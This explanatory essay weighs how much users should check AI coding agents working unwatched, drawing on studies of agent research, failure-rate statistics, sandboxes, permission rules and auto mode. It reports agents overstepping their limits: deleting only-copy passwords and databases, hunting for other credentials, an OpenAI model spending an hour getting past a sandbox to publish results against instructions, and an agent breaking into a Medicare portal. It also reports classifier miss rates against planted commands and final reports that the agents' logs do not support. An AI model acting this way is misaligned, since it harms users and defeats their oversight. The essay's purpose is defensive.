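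Research raises both of these last problems, and there is now some evidence on how agents handle such work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credits. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's write-up as they would a conference submission.

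The agents did nearly all of the engineering by themselves. They reviewed literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers fixed one bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

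The original authors nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started from sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dismissed them after testing them on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agents' papers also cited fewer works (16 and 36) than the originals (52 and 69).

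Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. A user who checked only that the experiments had run and that the numbers could be reproduced would have missed the problem, which was in the experiments the agents chose and the conclusions they drew from them.

The original authors recognized these faults from the finished papers alone. But they had spent months on the same questions, which few users of an agent have done. Someone who knew less might have learned more from the steps than from the papers. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method had shown some basic positive results. Anyone who had read the plan could have noticed that the agent stopped early.

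Asking another model to judge the result helped only partly. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later did, but it listed the most damaging ones alongside minor complaints. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Since both papers deserved rejection, we can't tell from the study whether the agents' own tool could distinguish good research from bad or would have rejected any paper.

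Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Reviewer bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because some faults were obvious. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, for instance, which would have disqualified them without review. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, failed in similar ways. Companies have since released stronger models that may do better, but the results show that an agent's success at the engineering is weak evidence that it has answered the question.

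### Four tasks compared

Four invented tasks show how the answers can differ.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to refactor a 3,000-line file, reorganizing the code without changing what it does. Focus mode fits this task well if the project has tests that cover nearly all of its features and finish in two minutes. The programmer doesn't care in what order the agent moved things, and can see from the diff whether the new structure is easier to read. The agent could still have made a test pass by weakening it, so the programmer should also check the diff for changes to the tests. Feature tests may also miss a loss of speed, which would need to be measured separately.

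Suppose a charity asks an agent whether donors who received a phone call gave more, and the agent answers that they gave 12% more. Rerunning the agent's script takes seconds but confirms only that the script produces 12%. The user can read the script to see whether the agent left out donors with missing records or let two very large gifts distort the average. But the script won't show whether the agent tried five comparisons and kept the one with the most striking answer, because the other four appear only in the intermediate steps. If the charity will base decisions on the number, it should specify the comparison before the agent starts, and someone should review the analyses in the transcript afterwards. For a quick look at the data that won't inform a decision, the user can leave the steps hidden.

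If a doctor asks an agent to summarize research on a drug's side effects, the doctor can fairly easily check the summary's claims against a few of the cited papers. Omissions are harder to check. A specialist may notice that an important trial is missing, but a newcomer won't. The steps help with this because they show what the agent searched for and whether it opened the full papers or only their abstracts. It makes sense for the doctor to work in focus mode and then open the transcript just to see the searches, rather than ask the agent to list them.

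A company has an agent delete customer records more than seven years old, except those involved in a legal dispute. A search afterwards finds no old records outside the disputes. This shows that the agent deleted everything it should have, but not that it spared the disputed records. If it deleted those too, the best evidence of the mistake may be gone with them. The company can avoid much of this problem by having the agent list the records it would delete before deleting anything, and having an employee compare the list with the legal department's file. The list is a result that a person can judge, so the agent can compile it in focus mode. The deletion itself is safe to leave unwatched only if the agent cannot delete anything outside the approved list and the company has a backup it knows how to restore.

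## Working out how much checking is worth its cost

When a result has passed its checks, the user can still open the hidden steps and read them. This takes time and usually turns up nothing. It pays when

cost of reading < p × d × L

Here p is the chance that the result contains a serious fault that the other checks missed, d is the chance that reading the steps would reveal it, and L is the loss the fault would cause if nobody found it.

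Suppose p is 2%, d is 50%, and reading the steps takes half an hour of someone's time at $80 an hour. Reading then costs $40 and has a 1% chance (2% × 50%) of revealing a serious fault. If the fault would cost $2,000, reading prevents an average loss of $20, so the user should skip it. If the fault would cost $50,000, reading prevents an average loss of $500, so the user should read the steps. Reading breaks even when the fault would cost $4,000.

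Few users know p or d to within a factor of two, but the rule is still useful because L varies much more. A fault may cost $50 in a throwaway script and $50,000 in a payroll system, so rough guesses at the other numbers are enough to decide either case.

L should include only the loss that reading could still prevent, so most of the harm from an email the agent has already sent doesn't count. It should also include losses to other people, such as customers. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $500, but the two aren't equivalent for a freelancer who would be bankrupted by losing $50,000. That freelancer has reason to read the steps even when, under the rule, reading isn't worthwhile.

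Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers, which is close to a d of 50%. But 50% may be too high for faults that have passed a test, because the test will have filtered out many of the obvious ones. If d is 20%, the break-even loss rises from $4,000 to $10,000.

A further test may be a better use of time than spending half an hour reading the steps. If the test takes ten minutes (about $13) and catches 40% of the remaining faults, it prevents an average loss of $16 when L is $2,000, so it is worth running even though reading the steps isn't. It also lowers p to about 1.2%, so reading the steps then pays only when L is above roughly $6,600. It makes sense, therefore, to run the cheap checks first and then decide whether to read the steps.

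### How many faults get past a test

The value of p depends on how often the agent produces faulty work and how good the other checks are. Suppose 10% of an agent's results are faulty, and the user has a test that catches 80% of faults and passes all sound work. Out of 1,000 results, 100 are faulty. The test catches 80 of these and passes the other 20, along with the 900 sound results. So 20 of the 920 results that pass are faulty, or about 2.2%.

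If a test caught only half the faults, 5.3% of the results that pass would be faulty. Rejecting some good work affects this share much less. If the better test also rejected a tenth of the sound results, the share would rise only to 2.4%, although the user would waste time on false alarms.

Not all of these faults are serious. If one in four is, p is about 0.5%, and the break-even loss for half an hour's reading is nearly $15,000. A user who counts every misspelled comment as a fault will overestimate p and read far too much.

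This calculation requires the agent's error rate before any testing. Users can estimate it from their own experience with the agent or from published measurements, but both are easy to misread.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails in 5% of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of 60 sessions in a row without a failure is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A user with that record can therefore treat it as just about compatible with a 5% failure rate, while higher rates would make it very unlikely.

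After n independent sessions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.) The bound falls to 2% after 150 such sessions and to 0.5% after 600. One failure in 60 sessions raises the bound from 5% to nearly 8%.

The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate is probably lower. A common way to estimate the true rate is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1 failure in 62, or 1.6%. That estimate is better for the calculations above, but the bound shows how much higher the true rate could plausibly be, which matters when a mistake would be very serious.

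Both figures assume that the user noticed every failure. If the user notices only half of them, 60 apparently clean sessions are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%. Unnoticed failures do happen. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

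The sessions also have to be independent, but success often depends on the task. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, runs each model six times on each of its tasks. On tasks that would take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the 60 sessions were ten kinds of job done six times each, and each kind always turned out the same way, the user would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

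People tend to give an agent bigger jobs once it has done well on small ones, so its track record is often weakest for the job they are about to start.

### How success falls with the length of a task

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. It pays skilled contractors to do most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts for each task. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

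These two horizons can differ greatly for the same model. GPT-5's were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes in August 2025, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). This means GPT-5 failed about half the time on two-hour tasks.

Newer models do much longer tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model's 80% horizon at four hours. In the same update, METR marked its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that its collection contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

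METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that long tasks are harder for agents mainly because they struggle to string many actions together, and less because they lack the skill for any single one.

The table below applies the earlier test, which catches 80% of faults, to tasks at each level of difficulty. It assumes that all faults are serious and that reading costs $40 and catches half of them.

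| Results faulty before the test | Results faulty after passing it | Loss above which reading pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | About $3,700 |
| 20% (a task at the 80% horizon) | 4.8% | About $1,700 |
| 50% (a task at the 50% horizon) | 16.7% | $480 |

So the same test gives much less assurance on a task at the edge of the model's ability. The steps of a longer session also take longer to read, which raises the break-even loss again. On the other hand, an agent sometimes reports that it has failed, and the user doesn't have to look for those failures. The table assumes that the agent presents every failure as a success.

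METR warns that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can safely run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the code well might need far less. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, because they have full instructions and software can score the result. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and their scores fell substantially in later work when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic scoring.

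The horizons come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to look at other work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a four-hour horizon in programming doesn't justify trusting an agent with a four-hour legal task.

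Even the programming figures are less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the rate at which horizons double by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by about as much as individuals differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a four-hour horizon could be anywhere from under two hours to about nine.

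METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, although many users would want close to that reliability before they stopped checking. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two published horizons implies 98% success only on tasks of about one minute. The exact figure means little because it is so far from the published points, but it illustrates how much shorter a task may have to be before an agent is nearly always right.

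METR's newest work adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the tests found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

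Agents' success rates are lower on real work than on METR's cleaner tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but in 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

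Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap between his figures and METR's probably comes from how people measure task length, because a specialist may need only a tenth of the time METR's contractors take. Even so, the company figures are probably a better starting point for someone whose requests are as messy as a researcher's.

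Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar conclusion at Epoch AI, a research organization. None of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch's own work met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

### Why a record expires

An agent's track record comes from a particular model, software and settings, any of which can change without the user noticing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code's work worse in March and April 2026.

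| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools |
| A new instruction limited how much the model wrote | 16 to 20 April | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

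Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic lowered the default because long pauses made the program look frozen, and its tests showed only a slight loss of quality on most tasks. Users could turn the effort back up, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic added notices about the setting.

The bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude kept working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing".

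Someone using focus mode isn't watching the agent, so they may well leave a finished session for an hour and then send a follow-up request, which would trigger this bug. The odd tool choices would then appear only in the hidden steps.

The new instruction limited the model's text between tool calls to 25 words and its final response to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. It took effect on the day Boris Cherny recommended focus mode. For four days, people who followed his advice relied on final reports that Anthropic had asked the model to keep short.

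The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic took over a week to find its cause. The writing limits had not lowered any score in several weeks of internal testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. Willison (2026) observed that the many complaints about quality were based on real problems, which the models themselves had not caused.

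One person's record is far too small to reveal a drop of this size. Someone whose success rate fell from 95% to 92% would need about 1,000 sessions before the change and 1,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. More dramatic faults are easier to notice, and Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find these.

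Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations and more gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less capable. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*, the blogger thezvi attributes such mistakes to Anthropic moving so quickly, and suggests that making three in about a month means it was overly aggressive. Claude Code went from version 2.1.97 in early April to 2.1.235 in August, so anyone who restarted their count at every release would never have a useful record.

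It is more reasonable to restart the count when the model or an important setting changes, and to give recent sessions more weight after ordinary releases. If 45 of the 60 clean sessions came before a new model and 15 after it, the upper bound based on the new model alone is 18%. The older sessions are still some evidence, since a new model often resembles the previous one. Old failures also go out of date. OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, half the October figure, so a user who gave up on a kind of task in spring may find that agents can now do it.

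### What random spot checks can find

Spot checks give a user fresh evidence after such a change and can reveal failures the user would otherwise miss, but they catch few individual faults. Suppose 5% of sessions are faulty and the user reads each session at random with a 10% chance. Each session then has a 0.5% chance of being both faulty and read, so over 100 sessions the chance of reading at least one faulty session is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

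That chance is an upper limit, because the user may read a faulty session and miss the fault. If the user notices half of the faults in the sessions they read, the chance of finding at least one falls to 22%. The user will therefore most likely find none of the roughly five faulty sessions among the 100. Reading ten sessions at half an hour each costs $400.

If 5% of sessions are faulty, a user who reads one in ten needs about 600 sessions, 60 of them read, to have a 95% chance of opening a faulty one. This is the 3/n rule again, where n is the 60 sessions the user read. The other 540 don't count towards n, even if they looked fine from the outside.

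Spot checks are therefore a poor way to protect any one valuable result. A user who would lose $50,000 if tonight's session went wrong should read that session whether or not it is randomly selected. Random reading is more useful for repeated work, because the user can apply what they learn to other sessions. For example, if a spot check shows that the agent skips a slow test whenever it is short of time, the user can search the other transcripts for the same shortcut and change the instructions for the next run. The decision rule counts only the loss that reading prevents in the session being read, so it undervalues reading when a user has just started giving an agent a new kind of work and has many similar sessions ahead.

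## Limiting what the agent can do while nobody watches

When a side effect can't be undone, the user has to prevent it by limiting what the agent can do. Checking the result is no substitute, because a correct spreadsheet looks the same whether or not the agent also posted the data on a public site, deleted a neighboring folder, or logged in with a password nobody gave it.

### Side effects behind a good result

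Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents do more than a harmless request calls for. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like a leftover but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four products in this example deleted the passwords too. A test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have counted those runs as successes.

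Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Every scenario contained a trap, and the runs did not use auto mode or a similar checker, so the rates in ordinary work are probably much lower. About one in five tasks triggered overstepping in *SNARE* (2026), another set of scenarios designed to provoke it.

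The damage from an agent's action depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because it is fully reversible and affects only the user's workspace. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Deleting a file is reversible only if a copy survives. Qu and colleagues recount that an agent in the code editor Cursor erased PocketOS's live database in 2026, along with a backup on the same storage volume. A side effect can also become harder to reverse while nobody knows about it. For example, a user can replace a leaked password in minutes, but only after learning of the leak.

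### Two cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an incident with an unreleased model trained for very long tasks. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour getting past a sandbox that should have blocked outside access, and then published its method.

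The method was a real improvement, so someone who looked only at the result would have seen excellent work. OpenAI says it caught this and other failures because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. The company quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions cite it, including one that a Claude model produced. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and restored it after adding safeguards.

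In the second case, nobody noticed for weeks. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach.

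OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. A summary of medical spending could have been accurate without showing that some of the figures came from files the agent had no right to open.

Both cases fell outside ordinary use because they involved internal models, and the agent in the Medicare case also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. They show that such side effects can happen, but not how often a customer's agent would cause them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's internal incident log that are closer to everyday work: one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches (separate lines of work on a program), another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

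### Six limits to set beforehand

The user can first limit the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into other systems. If the agent only needs to read sales figures, the user can give it a database account that can't change or delete them, even if the agent misunderstands the task. But narrow credentials don't prevent the agent from misusing the access it needs, and they help less if the agent can find broader ones. Anthropic's log describes an agent that met a login error and began searching settings files for other keys. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) describes a partial remedy for Linux users, in which commands in the sandbox can read a stand-in for a credential file and the software inserts the real value only when a request goes out.

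The user can also give the agent an isolated copy of the work. Programmers often use a worktree, a second folder for the same project with its own branch, so the agent's edits don't reach the main version until someone merges them. Since August, Claude Code's worktree isolation has also blocked shell commands that would reach the original folder. For office work, a duplicate of a spreadsheet serves the same purpose. In the earlier login session, a worktree would probably have saved the old test database, because the agent would have been searching a separate copy of the project. A worktree isolates only project files, though, so an agent working in one may still be able to change a live database or send an email.

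A sandbox can close some of those routes by having the operating system restrict which files and network addresses commands can reach. If an agent's commands can contact only two approved sites, the agent can't use a command to upload data to a third. Sandboxing also reduces interruptions, because commands can run inside the sandbox without approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer permission prompts in Claude Code.

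The agent can still damage anything inside the boundary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, so a connected email or chat service needs its own limit. Users also have to configure a sandbox correctly and adjust it for each new tool, which may tempt them to allow too much. The sandbox in the speedrun incident had been enough for earlier models, which stopped when it blocked them. A sandbox that has worked so far may not contain a more persistent model.

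Claude Code's permission rules let a user allow most commands and still forbid a few, because deny rules take priority over rules that require the agent to ask, and those take priority over allow rules. But the rules match how a command is written, and the same command can do very different things. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command for removing old build files and rebuilding a program. What it removes depends on a file in the project, so a command that deletes only build files in one project can delete the source code and the project's history in another.

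Rules that let an agent run any code in a programming language are riskier still, because a program can do almost anything. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code in the terminal had created an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python, which permit nearly as much.

A written instruction isn't a rule in this sense, because nothing enforces it. Many programmers write security instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code gives the model at the start of each session. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares such instructions with the program's built-in controls. The controls covered 16.6% of the instructions by an automated classifier's estimate, and human reviewers' labels suggested a much lower share. For example, no permission rule can enforce "never commit secrets",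 because rules don't inspect the content the agent saves.

Instructions are still worth writing. When prompts in Qu and colleagues' scenarios spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code never overstepped. When the researchers removed only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. One sentence about scope is an easy way to prevent many accidents, but it isn't a guarantee, since the speedrun model didn't follow a clear instruction about where to post.

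For agents that handle email or shopping, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups rules by everyday consequences: spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. These categories are sensible for users who can't judge commands.

Checkpoints help the user recover afterwards. Claude Code creates one at each prompt that starts a turn and saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can return to an earlier state with `/rewind`. But according to Anthropic, rewinding doesn't undo a shell command's changes to a file unless Claude had already used its editing tools on that file in the conversation. In the login session, the user could have restored session.py but not the database that the `find` command deleted.

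A checkpoint also helps only if someone notices the problem. Wu and colleagues tested a system that showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and let the agent undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of 102 tasks with a hidden harmful effect. The harm remained in 33 of the other 36. On a second set of tasks, the system left harm in 21.2% of tasks, slightly more than the 19.7% when the agent ran without any approval, because undoing changes on the computer can't take back a password that the agent has already sent.

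The last limit is a human gate, meaning a person has to act before anything is final. For example, the agent drafts an email and the user sends it, or the agent proposes a change and a colleague merges it. The gate is much stronger if the agent's account can't send or merge than if the agent is only instructed not to. It also helps programmers to check which step the gate controls. Since August, background Claude Code sessions that change code in a worktree have uploaded their branch to the shared project before finishing, so colleagues may see the work before the user has read it.

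People seem to take a few large decisions more seriously than many small ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Part of the gap must come from users rejecting plans that are safe but not what they want. However, an approval step can block only the actions that wait for it, so it can't prevent a deletion that happened an hour earlier.

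### How auto mode decides

Auto mode adds a check during the session. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without asking. A second model checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and changes outside the project folder. The user's deny and ask rules still apply, but auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let any program run.

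The second model works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. In Anthropic's original design, the second model read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the second model into approving something, and the results of the agent's steps because they may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. The company has since given the second model extra facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work.

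The second model decides whether the user authorized the action, a stricter test than whether the action would help. For example, if the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", the model should block a mass deletion of shared branches, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

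Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, except for users who had already set a different default. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, but scripted runs still started in Manual, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, so people who don't program may now be using it too.

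### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic first tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which matters little because the agent usually finds another way. Letting a dangerous action through matters much more, and how often that happens varies greatly between tests. The highest figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as canceling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people.

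| Test | Dangerous actions | Share that auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real cases of agents going too far | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic: artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: planted commands in an August study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to everyday use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

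Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be hard. Their result still shows where auto mode is weak. Of the 142 dangerous actions, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode never checks. Anthropic exempts these edits because a programmer can review and reverse them through version control, but that reasoning doesn't hold if the folder contains live data, such as a list of running jobs. Users can move such files elsewhere or add a rule that makes the agent ask before editing them. The second model allowed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check.

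Anthropic has improved auto mode since Ji and colleagues tested it in the spring. After working with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the share of deliberate attacks that got through from 12% to 7%. It also reports that hidden instructions failed to hijack any of three Claude models in auto mode, in 720 attempts on each. This is little evidence of auto mode's own effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

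The second model judges a command without seeing what it will do, and better judgment can't fully make up for that. Wu and colleagues built a checker called Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy first and then judges the effects. They compared it with auto mode inside Claude Code on tasks that hid a harmful action in an ordinary-looking tool. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Both used models from companies other than Anthropic, so the 62.7% doesn't measure Anthropic's own setup, and Wu and colleagues developed both Caper and the tasks. But the large gap suggests that trying an unfamiliar script on a copy first is well worth the trouble.

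Checking one action at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Reading a customer list and posting a file to a shared folder may each be fine, but together they can expose the customers' details. OpenAI responded to this problem by adding a monitor that follows the whole session.

### How well people answer permission prompts

The alternative is for the user to answer the prompts. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of them when it introduced auto mode, and 97% in August. These figures don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would also approve nearly all of them.

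Anthropic's August study is better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and once per session the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Auto mode had allowed only six of the commands that testers rejected, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

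The testers also got worse over time, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer looking after a live system would probably do better. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

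Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Independent research also suggests that prompts often fail. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information to judge the command. *When a Permitted Action Completes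 a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that people paid poor attention to permission screens long before agents existed. With agents, the action they are approving may also not contain what they need to know.

### Auto mode and focus mode together

Auto mode is now the default, so a new user who types `/focus` will usually have both settings on after choosing only one. That user neither approves nor sees most of the steps.

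The average user probably loses little protection by giving up the prompts, since the testers caught almost nothing that auto mode missed. Hiding the steps as well is riskier. Someone who uses auto mode with the steps visible may notice a wrong deletion a minute later and restore the file, or see a leaked password and change it. In focus mode, they may not find out until the backup has expired or a stranger has used the password.

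If an agent attempts one dangerous action in every 100 sessions, and auto mode misses 11% of those actions, one gets through about every 900 sessions. At the 81% miss rate for the ambiguous requests, one gets through about every 120. The first rate may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a damaged file with a good backup, but neither is acceptable if the agent can wipe a company's only customer database.

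The more harm an agent could do, the more the user should rely on limits that work without anyone's attention. For a contained programming task, auto mode with a worktree and a recent backup is probably enough. If the agent can reach live data, send messages or spend money, the user should remove any access the task doesn't need and add ask rules for the few serious actions that remain. Claude Code applies these rules even in auto mode. When a prompt appears in focus mode, the user should open the transcript before answering, especially if auto mode has just refused several actions in a row. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so for irreversible actions, withholding access is safer than relying on the user to read the prompt.

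## Reading the agent's final report

In focus mode, the user learns most of what they know about a session from the agent's final report on its own work. Even an accurate report leaves out most of the steps, and reports quite often contain a claim that the agent's log doesn't support. The user can still learn a lot from a report by working out what evidence each claim needs. This is easier if the user asks for that evidence before the agent starts.

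### How much of the work the report mentions

In September 2026, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with their actions in 5,851 coding sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. The sessions came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of transcripts from developers who had opted into a logging tool.

A session can leave three records: the plan the agent stated, the action log and the final report. The agent doesn't write the log, so the researchers could check the plan and the report against it. A language model split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. The researchers then sorted the planned steps, the claims and the logged actions into the same six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They also matched claims to individual actions, using fixed rules where a claim named a file or command and a language model for most of the others.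 This gave a measure of how much a report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

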